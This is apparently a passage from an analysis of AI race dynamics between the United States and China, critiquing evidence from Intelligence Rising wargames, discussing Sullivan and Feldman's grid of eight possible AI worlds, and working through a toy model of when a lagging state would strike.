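*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaled almost 200 hours of play. Groups outside conferences usually had eight to twelve players.

In the original tabletop design, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator then resolves all the moves together, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. A later online version, used for the 43 games, added conditions for a team to win and for everyone to lose.

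The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Players often negotiated agreements that later came under strain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. In most games, companies moved faster than governments could plan for. Governments mainly reacted to harm that had already happened, and even policies made in advance often came too late.

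These results show what can happen when many assumptions change at once and opponents respond, but they are much weaker evidence of what will happen. Companies raced ahead partly because the designers built the game so that they would unless governments acted early. Facilitators also decided matters such as how safe an advanced AI turned out to be. The same three people helped design the games, ran all of them, compared notes along the way and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

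The players weren't typical of governments either. Half of the groups outside conferences were students or people on training courses. All five conference games were at events of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. Most of the players knew more about AI than the general public, which probably made their research decisions more realistic, but their choices don't show how a president or a member of China's Politburo would react.

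The games also weren't an experiment in which, for example, facilitators gave half the teams a hidden lead and the other half a visible one. Suppose a visible lead raised the share of games ending in war from 30% to 60%. By the usual statistical rules, researchers would need about 84 games, half of each kind, for an 80% chance of detecting even this very large effect. That is nearly twice as many as the facilitators ran in four years, and it would test only one assumption.

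### A grid of eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman ask whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which combine to give eight possible worlds.

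| | Superintelligence is achievable | Progress levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is hard, China races | A struggle to get there first | A long innovation race |
| Copying is hard, China doesn't race | The United States alone at the top | A comfortable American lead |
| Copying is easy, China races | Powerful AI spreads quickly | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Copying is easy, China doesn't race | A brief American lead | AI spreads much as earlier technologies did |

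RAND's eight futures describe how centralised AI development affects nations. Sullivan and Feldman's grid is more useful for finding the source of an argument, because two people who disagree about export controls may be assuming different worlds. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, they would tighten chip controls as far as the controls can be enforced. If copying is easy because China has built a good alternative to American chips, the controls achieve almost nothing.

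The chances of a deal also depend on how the assumptions combine. Sullivan and Feldman think an agreement on mutual restraint would be fragile when copying is hard, because a side that cheated could gain so much. When copying is easy, both governments have more reason to fear that terrorists or rogue states will get superintelligence, so a deal may be more workable, though still hard to enforce.

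But Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the three answers influence one another. American export controls affect how hard copying is, and China's decision to race depends on how fast it thinks AI is progressing. If the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight. The scenario in which America alone dominates could therefore soon turn into the struggle in the row above it.

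Links between the assumptions change the odds of each outcome. If the three answers were independent coin tosses, each of the eight possible worlds would have a 12.5% chance. Suppose instead that China would race 90% of the time if superintelligence was achievable and 10% of the time if it wasn't. China would still race half the time overall, but the world with a race to superintelligence would have a 22.5% chance, and the world where America alone dominates would have a 2.5% chance.

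A grid can also leave out the most important question, which here is whether people can control superintelligence. None of Sullivan and Feldman's three assumptions covers it, although they suggest adding "beneficial" and "dangerous" superintelligence later. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey published in July 2026, used four worlds instead and asked experts about AI's capabilities and the institutions that might govern it.

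### Assumptions that move together

Suppose an analyst thinks b is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8, and s equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, with the other numbers at baseline. If both b and s are low, the left side of the strike condition is 0.03 and the laggard holds back. Raising only b brings it to 0.08, and raising only s brings it to 0.09, so the laggard still holds back in both cases. Testing one assumption at a time would therefore suggest that neither could cause a war. But raising both brings the left side to 0.24, and the laggard attacks.

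The chance of an attack then depends on whether b and s tend to be high at the same time.

| Relation between b and s | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Independent | 25% |
| Always both high or both low | 50% |
| One is always high when the other is low | 0% |

The analyst's uncertainty about b is the same in every row, and so is their uncertainty about s, so researching each number separately could not show which row is right.

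Real events often change several numbers at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose China's best way to stop American AI is to cut off chips from Taiwan. In a fast takeoff, b might be 0.8 but s only 0.35, because the race would probably end before the shortage hurt. If c is still 0.1, the left side is 0.14 and China attacks. A slower takeoff might reduce b to 0.45, which by itself would lower the left side to 0.08 and prevent the attack. But a chip shortage does more damage in a long race. If s rose to 0.6, the left side would be about 0.14 again, and China would attack.

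A better test starts with an event and changes every number the event affects. In late 2026 Chinese leaders may put b at about 0.1, which makes the left side 0.03 if the other numbers are at baseline. Suppose they learn that a takeoff has begun in the United States and raise b to 0.3. The left side rises to 0.09, just too low for an attack. If Washington also responds to the takeoff by moving its AI research to a few large sites, s rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and the left side reaches 0.105, which is high enough for China to attack.

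A credible guarantee worth 0.02 would be enough to prevent that attack. That is about a ninth of what the baseline case requires, and only twice the generous estimate of what the 2026 agreements already provide.
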